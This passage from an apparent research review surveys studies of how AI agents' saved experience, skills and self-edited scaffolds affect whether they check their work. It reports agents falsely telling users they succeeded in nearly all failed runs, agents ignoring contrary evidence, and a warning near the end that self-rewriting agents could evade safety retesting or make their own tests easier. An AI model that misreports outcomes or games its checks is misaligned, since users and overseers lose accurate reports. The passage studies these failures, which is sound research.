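In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that an agent's own successes stop it from checking. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar takes an event's participants in a field called `attendees`, and the other in `guests`.

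An agent first completes a task on one version of a service, and the researchers keep only successful attempts. The agent then gets a similar task, either on the same version, where its experience is current, or on the other version, where it is outdated. Other agents get only the second task. The change is silent because the service accepts a request in the old form and gives its usual reply, but it creates an event without participants or sets the lowest priority instead of the highest.

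Real services behave like this too. In Todoist, a to-do app, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. Xu and colleagues also cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unrecognized field.

The agents could always search the current documentation, but in some conditions it was incomplete. For instance, it might give the priority range as 1 to 4 without specifying which end is highest. These are the success rates, averaged over six models.

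| What changed, and where the agent could read about it | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, not documented | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Field or value, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, in the documentation only | 88% | 100% | 42% |

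The first row has the most striking numbers, but it is not the best evidence that agents are careless. Agents without experience had to guess, and often guessed right. For example, they always succeeded when January was month 1, and 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with outdated experience reasonably trusted a rule that had worked before and that nothing they could read contradicted. Their mistake was failing to check the result afterwards.

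The failures in the third row are harder to excuse because the agent could see a definition that listed `guests`. It still failed about half the time, usually because it had written `attendees`. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

Agents with experience had largely stopped looking things up. When only the documentation listed the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making its first change, but only 1% of those with outdated experience did. Agents with current experience hardly ever searched either. This did them no harm, but they had no way of knowing that their experience was still current.

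Nearly all the agents that failed told the user they had succeeded. They did so in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

When agents used the old form, their success depended almost entirely on whether they read back the stored result. Xu and colleagues traced 350 of the runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, and the agent used the old form in 281 of them. It read back the result in 97 of those 281 runs, and 94 of the 97 succeeded. It did not read back the result in the other 184, and 183 of them failed. Models differed greatly in how often they read back results. Qwen3.8-Flash always did and succeeded in all of these runs, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5%.

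More experience made results worse, as it had for Crooks and McNeil's students. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. The share that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

### Experience saved as notes or code

In the tests described so far, the agent's earlier work stayed in its conversation. Xu and colleagues also had agents save what they had learned, either as a note or as a reusable Python script with a note. A saved script is a self-built scaffold, so this part of the study is direct evidence on this report's question. The new tasks referred back to the earlier ones with phrases such as "my review panel", so agents without any memory almost always failed.

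| Where the experience was | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Note | 99% | 72% |
| Script and note | 91% | 61% |

An outdated note lowered success by 27 percentage points, and an outdated note and script together lowered it by 30. The difference is well within the margin of error, so adding the script did no clear extra harm. But nobody tested a script without a note, and 92% of the notes that came with scripts also recorded the old field or value. The note did less harm than the full conversation, with or without a script. Agents with this saved experience searched the documentation in roughly a quarter of runs, compared with 2% for agents that still had the conversation. Xu and colleagues didn't test why. Agents may be less likely to copy a note than a complete example of a call that worked.

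Even outdated scripts were much better than nothing in these tasks, because they still held the names and details the agent needed. An agent that deleted its saved code whenever it suspected a change would lose those details along with the outdated parts.

### What gets an agent to check

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies on agents whose conversations contained outdated experience. The table gives the results for agents that had complete documentation. Under the same condition, agents with current experience needed 2.9 model calls per task.

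| What the researchers added | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% | 3.9 |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The documentation itself, next to the request | 99% | 2.9 |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

The notice gave the date of the update and pointed to the documentation, yet few agents acted on it. The instruction in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing orders, did harm. Agents obeyed it in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second tasks. They seem to have treated the matter as settled; one model wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search". When the researchers put the same instruction next to the new request, every agent searched the documentation and 99% succeeded.

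Reading the documentation can't help if the answer isn't there. With incomplete documentation, the instruction next to the request again made every agent search, but success rose only from 23% to 25%. Reading back the result raised success to 69%, but took 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with current experience. An agent would make some of these extra calls on every task, including the great majority where nothing had changed.

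A service can also do some of the checking by returning the stored event or task after each change. With this change, agents succeeded 79% of the time instead of 45%, and needed an average of 4.6 model calls. They still failed in 77 runs, and in 59 of these the agent left the result uncorrected even though the reply showed that it was wrong.

A further experiment suggests an easier way to keep agents checking. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own first task with an example they had written, in which the agent made its request and then read back the result. After this example, 84% of agents also read back the result of the second task, compared with 30% after their own first task, and the success rate when their experience was outdated rose from 46% to 88%. When the researchers cut the checking step from the example, the success rate was 58%. Agents apparently copy a whole procedure,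 including any check it contains. A saved script that always read back what it had written might therefore protect an agent from its own outdated code, though nobody has tested this on scripts.

### Prohibitions that nobody rechecks

An agent may also save a rule against doing something, which gives it even less reason to check again. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories about a business, each linked to its source record. One was a warning against offering a targeted discount because an earlier discount had lost customers. The agent could read two of the six records before a competitor cut its prices and the agent had to choose a response.

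In half of the cases, a newer record had withdrawn the warning against discounts, and an agent that opened the link would have seen both records. Agents opened the link only about one time in five. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory and left the rest, they opened the same link about two times in three. Nakayashiki had found in earlier work that agents mainly check memories that support the plan they already have. An agent that has read the warning plans something other than a discount, so it checks the facts behind that other plan.

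As a result, agents followed the withdrawn warning in 77% of cases. Those that saw the correction abandoned the warning: in the first run of the experiment, all 32 agents that chose to open the link made the decision the newer record supported, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not open it. When the software used one of the two checks to open the link for them, 145 of 150 agents decided correctly, compared with 34 of 150 when agents chose both checks themselves. This difference measures the harm caused by leaving the link unopened. A real agent could not adopt the same policy, because it relied on Nakayashiki's knowledge of which memory was out of date.

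In one set of tests, agents allowed two checks chose to check the outdated warning 17% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. With four checks, they chose it 89% of the time, compared with 67% at random. So the agents were willing to question the warning, but they ranked it low and usually didn't reach it when they had only two checks.

Adding the date of the newest record to each memory did not noticeably change what agents checked, much like the update notice in Xu and colleagues' study. A one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on something they might do worked far better. In a test where three memories stated limits and one of the three was out of date, the rule raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points when agents could make two checks.

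Nakayashiki wrote the memories, so this too is only indirect evidence about what agents do with rules they wrote themselves. But an agent could easily apply the same rule to its own move checker. If it can test only a few of the checker's prohibitions, it could start with those that block a move it would otherwise like to make. This also avoids testing moves nobody would want to play.

### What saved skills add and what they cost

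Developers have agents save skills because skills often work. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a short guide that a model distills from earlier runs, with steps to follow, things to check and mistakes to avoid. On matched tasks from three benchmarks, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill, 55.9% with a cleaned-up record of the same runs, and 59.1% with neither.

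The average gain is small, but the effect of a skill depends heavily on which runs it was built from. The researchers built skills from different mixtures of five earlier runs and tested them with two agents on three benchmarks, giving six comparisons for each mixture. In all six, skills built from five successful runs beat having no skill by 11 to 29 percentage points, while skills built from five failed runs did worse than no skill by 2 to 11 points. An agent that has not yet solved a kind of problem may therefore be better off not saving advice about it.

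Skills mostly helped by giving agents a reliable order of steps. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. But in 10.0% of runs with a skill, the agent ignored the guidance or misapplied it, sometimes by following it mechanically when its assumptions no longer held. Wrong algorithms were almost as common with skills (7.4%) as without them (8.3%), so a good procedure did little to help an agent that had misunderstood the problem. The test environments also stayed the same, which suits saved procedures.

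Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, looked at tasks that resemble a past success but need a different tool. They measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong tool just before it named one. Their measure is

$$m = \max_{y \in \text{wrong}} \ell(y) - \max_{y \in \text{right}} \ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the score the model gives to the first piece of a tool's name, and "right" includes calling no tool. The model turns these scores into probabilities, so each extra point of $m$ makes the wrong choice about 2.7 times as likely relative to the right one.

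Without skills, $m$ averaged 7.31 on such tasks. With two skills from similar past successes, it rose to 10.71, which multiplies the odds of the wrong choice by about 30. When each skill also included guidance on when to use it, when to avoid it and how to recover from a mistake, $m$ fell to 2.26. The longer prompt caused some of that fall, because padding of the same length lowered $m$ to between 5.14 and 6.60.

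These numbers probably overstate the practical effect. At 7.31, the model already preferred the wrong tool by more than 1,000 to 1 on a typical example, so ordinary skills could hardly make its choice worse. At 2.26, it still preferred the wrong tool by roughly 10 to 1. The measure shows which way skills push a model, but success on whole tasks better shows how much that matters.

On AppWorld, Qwen3-32B solved 62.5% of tasks without skills, 66.1% with ordinary skills and 76.2% with skills that stated their limits. For a much larger Qwen model, the figures were 35.1%, 53.0% and 54.8%, so ordinary skills brought nearly all of the gain. But ordinary skills sometimes hurt performance. On a test of tool calls, they lowered the larger model's accuracy from 44.5% to 40.0% on tasks with missing parameters, where an agent shouldn't simply carry on as usual. Stating the skills' limits raised accuracy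 back to 44.0%.

Lin and colleagues designed a pipeline that wrote these skills from logged runs, so the agents did not choose the format. Still, an agent that writes its own skills could record their limits with little effort. It knows more about those limits when it writes the skill than it will in a later session, when it may see only a list of steps.

### When the agent can see the failure

Agents are better at abandoning an old method when it visibly fails. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the adapted test, an agent schedules meetings over 90 turns with three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group works at a time, and calls to the others return a failure message. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye saved a session and resumed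 it several times, so that copies of an agent with the same history could face different changes.

If early habits had lasting effects, the order of the changes should matter. Ye compared agents whose working group changed from A to B to A to B with agents whose working group changed from A to B to C to B. For each of four models, the share of calls that went to the working group in the final stretch differed by at most 0.06 between the two histories, so the latest change mattered much more than the changes before it.

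This is good evidence against a strong form of path dependence, at least within one session, but it covers only one pair of routes. History did affect which groups agents left out. When the working group changed at turn 40 to one that had never worked before, agents left the new group out entirely on 13% to 57% of turns, depending on the model. When it changed back to group A, which had worked at the start, they left A out on 0% to 25%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also tended to settle on one group early in a session and stay with it, whether or not that group still worked.

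GPT-5.5 followed a single fixed routine in 9% of the stretches between changes, compared with 50% to 66% for the other models. It usually called the working group along with one or two of the broken ones, so it completed most tasks but wasted many calls. Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half of its calls there after each of three changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13, even if it completes every task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 on average.

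Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models improved little, with MiMo-V2.5 going from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32. A sentence in the prompt was enough to break the habit in the stronger models. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from dropping calls to broken tools, because it had already been calling the working one most of the time.

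Tool descriptions also changed how widely agents searched. Ye described another set of tools, divided into five groups, either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on every turn when they were described as one service, and about one when they were described as rivals. Narrowing its search raised its score, because it tended to settle on a group that worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite narrowed its search almost as much but usually settled on a broken group. Ye supplied the tools and wrote the descriptions, but an agent that names and documents its own tools could influence its later choices in the same way.

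An instruction to switch after a failure is useful only if the agent can tell that it has failed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a request in the old form got the same reply as a correct one, so the instruction would never have applied. They suggest that services could reject unknown fields, so that using a renamed field's old name would produce a visible error, though they did not test this. This check would not catch a priority number whose meaning had been reversed, because the old request would still be valid.

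## Whether early self-edits steer later ones

In Ye's meeting-scheduling test, the order of earlier changes hardly affected which tools agents used at the end, but those agents could not edit their own software. When an agent can, each accepted edit stays in place and helps produce the next one, so an early choice could matter for much longer.

### Path dependence in markets and organizations

The standard account of lock-in is the economist Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while technology B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after that, because A keeps improving while B stays at 4. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but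 B would have been worth 34 after the same number.

Chance can also decide the winner. If some people prefer A, others prefer B, and they arrive in random order, a few early A users may push A so far ahead that even people who prefer B choose it. The same market might settle on B if it started again.

Lock-in is hard to prove because it takes evidence about the option that lost. Many economists thought the QWERTY keyboard was an inferior design that survived because typists had already learned it. In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for the alternative Dvorak layout was weak, so QWERTY may not have been inferior.

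James March described a similar trap inside organizations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining what already works, and exploration means trying things that may not work. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that learns from its results tends to do too much of it. In March's simulation, members learned from a set of official beliefs, which also moved toward the beliefs of the members who knew more. Organizations learned more when their members adopted the official beliefs slowly, because the members kept their own views long enough for the organization to learn from them.

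A scaffold can have increasing returns in Arthur's sense. An agent that writes a parser will soon write tools that call it, tests that rely on its output and notes that use its terms. Replacing the parser then means changing all of them. A loop that accepts only improvements may reject the replacement, because a half-finished version scores worse than the old parser.

Researchers could look for path dependence by running one agent many times from the same start on the same tasks. The runs will differ because language models choose their words partly at random. If the process is path dependent, runs that wrote different code early on will still differ after many more edits. If researchers start two groups of runs with different early code, they need to compare the gap between the groups with the spread within each. To show lock-in, they would also have to show that a better scaffold was available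 and that the worse group had stopped moving toward it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known agent that edits its own scaffold is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. The Darwin version tests its rewrites instead of proving anything about them. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes its loop, which has four steps:

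1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. It usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the log of that failure and proposes an improvement that should help in general.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Working children join the archive.

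An agent with score $s$ (between 0 and 1) and $c$ children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}.$$

High scores raise this weight, and existing children lower it. Suppose the original agent solves 20% of its tasks and its first child solves 22%. Always editing the better agent would mean never returning to the original. With the archive, the original has a weight of about 0.024 and the child about 0.057, so the system still picks the original 29% of the time. If the first edit has made a later redesign difficult, the system could still reach that redesign from the original.

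This protection weakens as scores spread out. If two agents have the same number of children, one that scores 50% has about ten times the weight of one that scores 20%. The archive also helps only if its agents work in different ways, and different code doesn't guarantee that. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much two scaffolds' code differed and how much their scores differed.

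### What the machine's logs show

Rong He reanalyzed the public logs of six runs to test whether the first failure an agent happens to work on steers everything that follows. If failures direct edits, a child should solve the task that prompted its edit more often than it solves its parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, children solved the prompting task 12 times (8.3%) and the other tasks 11.6% of the time. If the choice of failure made no difference, they would have solved the prompting task about 16 times. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so any real effect is probably small.

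The system's design may explain this, because the agent that writes the code receives only the general proposal, not the failure behind it. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the file editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. If the model's general ideas about good tools matter more than the failures it happens to encounter, separate runs should turn out more alike.

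When agents edited themselves, 49% of edits produced a working agent on SWE-bench and 75% did on Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several languages. When the original agent edited all of its descendants instead, the figures were 33% and 23%. On SWE-bench, the original agent's success rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while that of the self-editing agents rose from 43% to 55%. The descendants' code had apparently changed in ways that the original agent handled badly. However, edits by higher-scoring agents did not raise the score by more than edits by lower-scoring ones.

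Starting from 20% on SWE-bench, the best agent reached 50% with the archive and 23% without it. But the version without the archive always edited the latest working agent, whatever its score, so it kept bad edits as well as good ones. A fair test of the archive would compare it with a single lineage of agents that keeps only improvements.

Selection matters a lot here because a typical edit in the main run repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated this run with edits that had no effect on average, and selection alone still raised the best score to a median of 51%. The benefits of good edits also lasted, since the children of an agent that scored 10 points higher than another tended to score about 6.5 points higher. Developers want that kind of persistence, and it doesn't show that the agents missed a better design. Each version of the system was also run only once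 on each benchmark, so we can't tell from the logs whether repeated runs would remain different from one another.

### A faulty rule that survived its own failures

Rong He also ran smaller experiments in which a model revised its own written instructions. In one, he planted faulty rules in the instructions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then showed it one failed question and the correct answer. One rule, to write counts in words, cut accuracy on counting questions from 90% to zero because the expected answers were numerals.

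The model made 12 revisions after failures that this rule had caused, and none undid the damage. In six cases, it wrote that the agent had not followed the rule, although the agent had followed it exactly. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly. This comes close to theory-laden observation, since the model used the rule to explain failures that should have counted as evidence against it.

The model did much better with another planted rule, to round results to the nearest ten, which it limited in five of six cases. The prompt had asked the model to keep the rules about answer format, which might have protected the rule about words. But when a second prompt allowed the model to change those rules, it fixed the problem in only one of 11 further cases. The evidence is indirect because the researcher, not the model, wrote the rules. A stronger model might also have noticed the mistake.

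Another experiment comes closer to the test for path dependence. Eight runs started from the same instructions, which contained the rounding rule, and went through eight rounds of edits. Each round began with a random failure, and the system kept an edit unless it lowered the score on a separate set of questions. Eight more runs could change only one section of the instructions at a time. Accuracy on new questions rose an average of 14.5 points in the first group and 13.3 in the second, and removing the rounding rule helped both.

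These runs therefore reached the same repair despite different early failures. But the instructions had one obvious fault, so early choices could make little difference. Runs are more likely to remain different when several designs would work.

### Why long runs stall

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The evidence is indirect because the models edited programs for mathematical and programming-contest problems rather than their own scaffolds. The process is similar, though, since the systems repeatedly chose an earlier program, had a model edit it, and scored the result.

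The models spent most of their effort on edits that seldom helped, and the most common type of edit was tuning numbers. Edits that brought in an outside software library were rare, but their odds of raising the score were about 3.6 times those of other edits. For changes to a program's overall design, the ratio was about 1.5. In March's terms, the models exploited too much and explored too little.

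On the mathematical problems, the models weren't very good at exploitation either. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the runs and let a standard optimizer make 24 attempts at tuning their numbers. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run. One run ended at 0.521, although it had already produced a program whose design was good enough to reach 0.886 after tuning.

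The winning program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most rounds went into branches that did not produce the winner. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted, usually about five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is unavoidable, because the stock of deleted lines keeps increasing and many lines of code are short and common. Even so, much of the repetition looks like the models forgetting earlier edits rather than being locked in by them, and listing recent deletions in the prompt might reduce it.

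To see how much depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that set a new best score and gave a model the prompt behind each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Some drop is expected because the original edits were among the luckiest of their runs. Chance therefore changes the code much more than the score, and runs with very different programs may perform about equally well.

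### Edits that meet new tasks

Early edits can also fail to help when the tasks change. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) had a second instance of each agent's model revise the scaffold using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench. They chose the version that did best on 10 other tasks and tested it on 34 new ones. Across three models, average success was 63.2% with both the original and revised scaffolds.

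With only 34 tasks, the test could have missed a gain of several points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the edits encoded shortcuts for the tasks that had produced them. But if the edits had seriously narrowed what the agents could do, the new scaffolds should have done worse than the originals, and on average they didn't.

A method published in December did carry over to new tasks. In *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a rule with a trigger that recognizes a situation and advice on what the agent should reconsider. The method discards rules that apply almost everywhere or depend on the original task's solution. The rules came from 300 attempts at 100 tasks, and Xia and colleagues tested them on two other benchmarks with three models, each in two scaffolds. All 12 combinations improved, by 1.1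 to 7.9 points. This consistency makes some real gain likely, although the confidence intervals for the two highest-scoring combinations include zero.

Edits become riskier as an agent gets better. If it already solves a share $p$ of its tasks, and an edit fixes a share $r$ of its failures but breaks a share $q$ of its successes, the net change is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q.$$

In one combination, the agent started at 73.2%. The rules fixed about 49% of its failures and broke about 13% of its successes, for a net gain of about 3 points. If the agent had started at 90%, rules that fixed the same share of failures would have raised its score only if they broke less than about 5% of its successes.

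When Xia and colleagues kept the triggers but replaced the advice to reconsider with a fixed correction, success fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, below the unedited scaffold's 73.2%. Rules based on 25 or 50 of the tasks also did worse than no rules, while those based on 75 or 100 did better. An agent that stopped revising its rules after a short early period could easily keep some that lower its success rate.

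### A rule to submit the simplest model

*RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, provides the clearest case of a self-written rule that hurt a new task. The researchers had four self-revising systems learn from one set of tasks, then froze them and tested them on 20 new ones. Depending on the system and what it had learned from, the average score changed by between −3.3% and +2.6%. Half of the 24 resulting versions did worse than their originals.

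One of the systems was HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit the procedure by which it makes edits. During learning, it found that validation had overstated the accuracy of its chosen statistical models. It therefore saved a rule in its memory to submit the simplest candidate when several score within one standard error of the best. Statisticians use a similar rule to avoid fitting noise.

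One of the new tasks was to predict the flow of carbon dioxide for every half-hour of 2018, given the weather at the time. The agent had training data from 2015 to 2017 and validated each candidate by leaving out one year at a time. With only three results per candidate, the standard error was large, so a very simple candidate counted as tied with the best. It predicted the historical average for each month and time of day, ignoring the weather.

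Two of the three runs submitted the historical average, and the third averaged it with a model that used weather data. All three scored lower than every run of the original agent, which had fitted models to the weather data. Under the rule, a near tie counted as evidence that the extra complexity wasn't worth much, but the candidates nearly tied here mostly because there were too few years of data to tell them apart.

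HyperAgents' average score on the five life-science tasks fell about 3%, from 0.4993 to 0.4841, on a scale where a reference solution scores 0.5. The carbon dioxide task may not account for all of that loss. Xu and colleagues also picked this example because it was the clearest decline of its kind. The example is still direct evidence, because the system wrote the rule itself, although as a note rather than code.

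Another system, EvoScientist, learned a lesson that had the opposite effect. It learned from chemistry tasks that validation should imitate the final test. When two physics tasks asked for predictions beyond the observed range, it mostly validated its models by forecasting forward, and its average physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541. EvoScientist had saved a way to check its choices on a new task, whereas HyperAgents had saved the choice itself. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that advice to reconsider works better than a fixed correction.

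### Progress that began after self-modification

Self-edits can also greatly improve results. Wang and colleagues found this on ARC-AGI-3, where agents could write notes, skills and tools for the game they were playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could save only memories, and 77.5 when it could edit the full scaffold. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. These edits did not have to transfer to other games.

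*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches for better programs and can rewrite nearly every part of how it searches, including how it chooses parents, which candidates it keeps, what instructions it gives its helper agents and how it diagnoses problems. The agent had up to 100 attempts on each of 21 tasks and first changed itself after a median of four attempts. In seven runs, no attempt beat the starting program until the agent had made its first change.

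| Task | Attempts before the first self-edit | Starting result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm (graphics-chip program) | 8 | 0.99× speed | 19.35× |
| ConvDiv (graphics-chip program) | 3 | 0.95× speed | 5.93× |
| AHC008 (programming contest) | 5 | 3.67 million points | 8.88 million |
| AHC039 (programming contest) | 5 | 3,730 points | 3,798 |
| AHC025 (programming contest) | 3 | cost of 3.81 million | 0.64 million |
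| AHC027 (programming contest) | 4 | cost of 9.05 million | 7.70 million |
| EPLB (balancing computer workloads) | 2 | score of 0.127 | 0.147 |

The timing alone is weak evidence that the self-edits caused the progress, because the original setup got only two to eight attempts in these runs. If each attempt had a 10% chance of beating the starting program, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues also say that the timing doesn't identify a cause. A better test would let the original setup use all 100 attempts.

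The LayerNorm case is more convincing because the agent found a specific fault. Seven of its first eight attempts failed because the testing software mishandled programs with an indented import line. Most further attempts of the same kind would have failed the same way. Once the agent understood the problem, it produced a program that ran 16 times as fast as the standard version.

The agent also made harmful edits and sometimes corrected them. In AHC025, its survival rule mistakenly kept the five weakest candidates. The agent noticed this in its records, fixed the rule and revived a program it had discarded. The winning program descended from that one. Without a record of discarded programs, the agent could have fixed the rule but not recovered the program. In 12 of the 21 runs, the agent withdrew or reversed at least one of its earlier changes.

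AHC026 hints at how lock-in might develop. Major redesigns brought substantial gains only when they started from programs smaller than about 27 kilobytes, but the initial survival rule, which kept the highest-scoring programs, had eliminated the small ones. The agent responded by protecting the strongest small program. If each addition raises the score a little but makes the program harder to redesign, a search that keeps only the highest-scoring programs may discard the best starting points for a redesign.

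### How a fixed model's reach could grow

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a general argument that self-edits can extend what an agent does. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to a workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more, within limits.

They describe an agent as a pair $(W, C)$, where $W$ is the model's fixed parameters and $C$ is a scaffold that can change. The reachable set contains all the changes the agent can make to its work with that model and scaffold. Let $V(z)$ be the quality of a draft $z$, and let $\eta_t$ be the gain in round $t$. If nothing in the reachable set has a quality above $B$, then

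$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V(z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the first draft. An agent that starts at 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.7 can gain 0.1 per round for at most five rounds. The gains must eventually shrink toward zero unless the ceiling rises.

The argument about self-editing rests on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting $C$ can enlarge the reachable set while $W$ stays the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to attempt repairs that it previously couldn't check. The second is that each model has a ceiling, $V^*(W)$, that it can't exceed with any scaffold it could build. If both are true, an agent whose model is frozen must eventually stop improving, but it may improve faster before then if it writes a useful tool.

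Lock-in can occur even if both assumptions hold. A rewrite can also shrink the reachable set, for example by adding a move checker that forbids castling. $V^*(W)$ refers to the best scaffold the model could build, but a real loop can only reach that scaffold through edits it accepts. Suppose an agent that scores 0.6 could reach 0.9 only through a version that scores 0.4. A loop that keeps only improvements would stop at 0.6, while one that also archived the weaker version could continue from it.

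Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed but not run an experiment to test their first assumption. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that lets the agent write and keep its own tools. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If that share is the same for all four, these scaffolds don't widen the range of tasks the agent can solve. If the share keeps rising within a run only when the agent can write tools, that would support the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 comparison resembles part of this design, but it didn't measure which games the agents could solve with many more attempts.

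Two Claude models with a fixed scaffold had four rounds to repair each of 55 software problems, and the average gain shrank from round to round. The amount of code changed also fell over the course of real AI-assisted programming sessions, but it fell in much the same way for programmers working before AI tools. The argument predicts this decline, but ordinary editing could also explain it.

If the first assumption is true, it matters for safety audits. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly call for new tests after training events, such as the end of a training run, so an agent that rewrites its tools between those tests could become more capable without being retested. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track whether a scaffold is extending itself, as well as whether the model has changed. This would cause some false alarms, because a growing scaffold doesn't always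 bring larger gains. They also warn that an agent that can rewrite its own tests might raise its score by making them easier.

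## Whether the scaffold or the model is to blame

When Rong He planted a faulty rule in a small model's instructions, the model revised those instructions 12 times and never undid the damage, even though no self-written code kept it from seeing the evidence. Agents that keep bad code may also neglect anomalies because of how developers trained the model, in which case they would do so inside any scaffold, and removing the self-written code would change little.

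### Results that agents collected and never used

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains, including molecular simulation, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure. In three, it has to infer something hidden, namely which ions a solution contains, the structure of an unknown molecule, or how a network of resistors is wired. In the eighth, it plans how to synthesize a molecule.

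The researchers combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its next action as text. In the other scaffold, it fills in a structured request to a tool. The researchers supplied both scaffolds and all the tools, and agents carried nothing over between tasks, so no agent had a self-built scaffold.

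To study how agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of 626 ReAct runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. Claude then drew links between the steps, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. A result that led to no later step counted as ignored.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| Collected a result and never used it | 68% |
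| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude simulated the spectrum of the molecule it suspected. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", and then submitted that molecule anyway, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

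The 68% is easy to misread because it counts every run with at least one unused result. An agent that used 90% of its results and collected ten per run would still leave at least one unused in about 65% of its runs. Claude left at least one result unused in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS in only 35%, but Claude also made more tool calls, scored highest and revised its hypotheses most often.

The 26% has a similar problem, because it is a share of all runs, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's first idea. Claude revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. For GPT-4o the figures were 21% and 24%. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*) that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. That is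 true of many runs but too strong as a general description of Claude.

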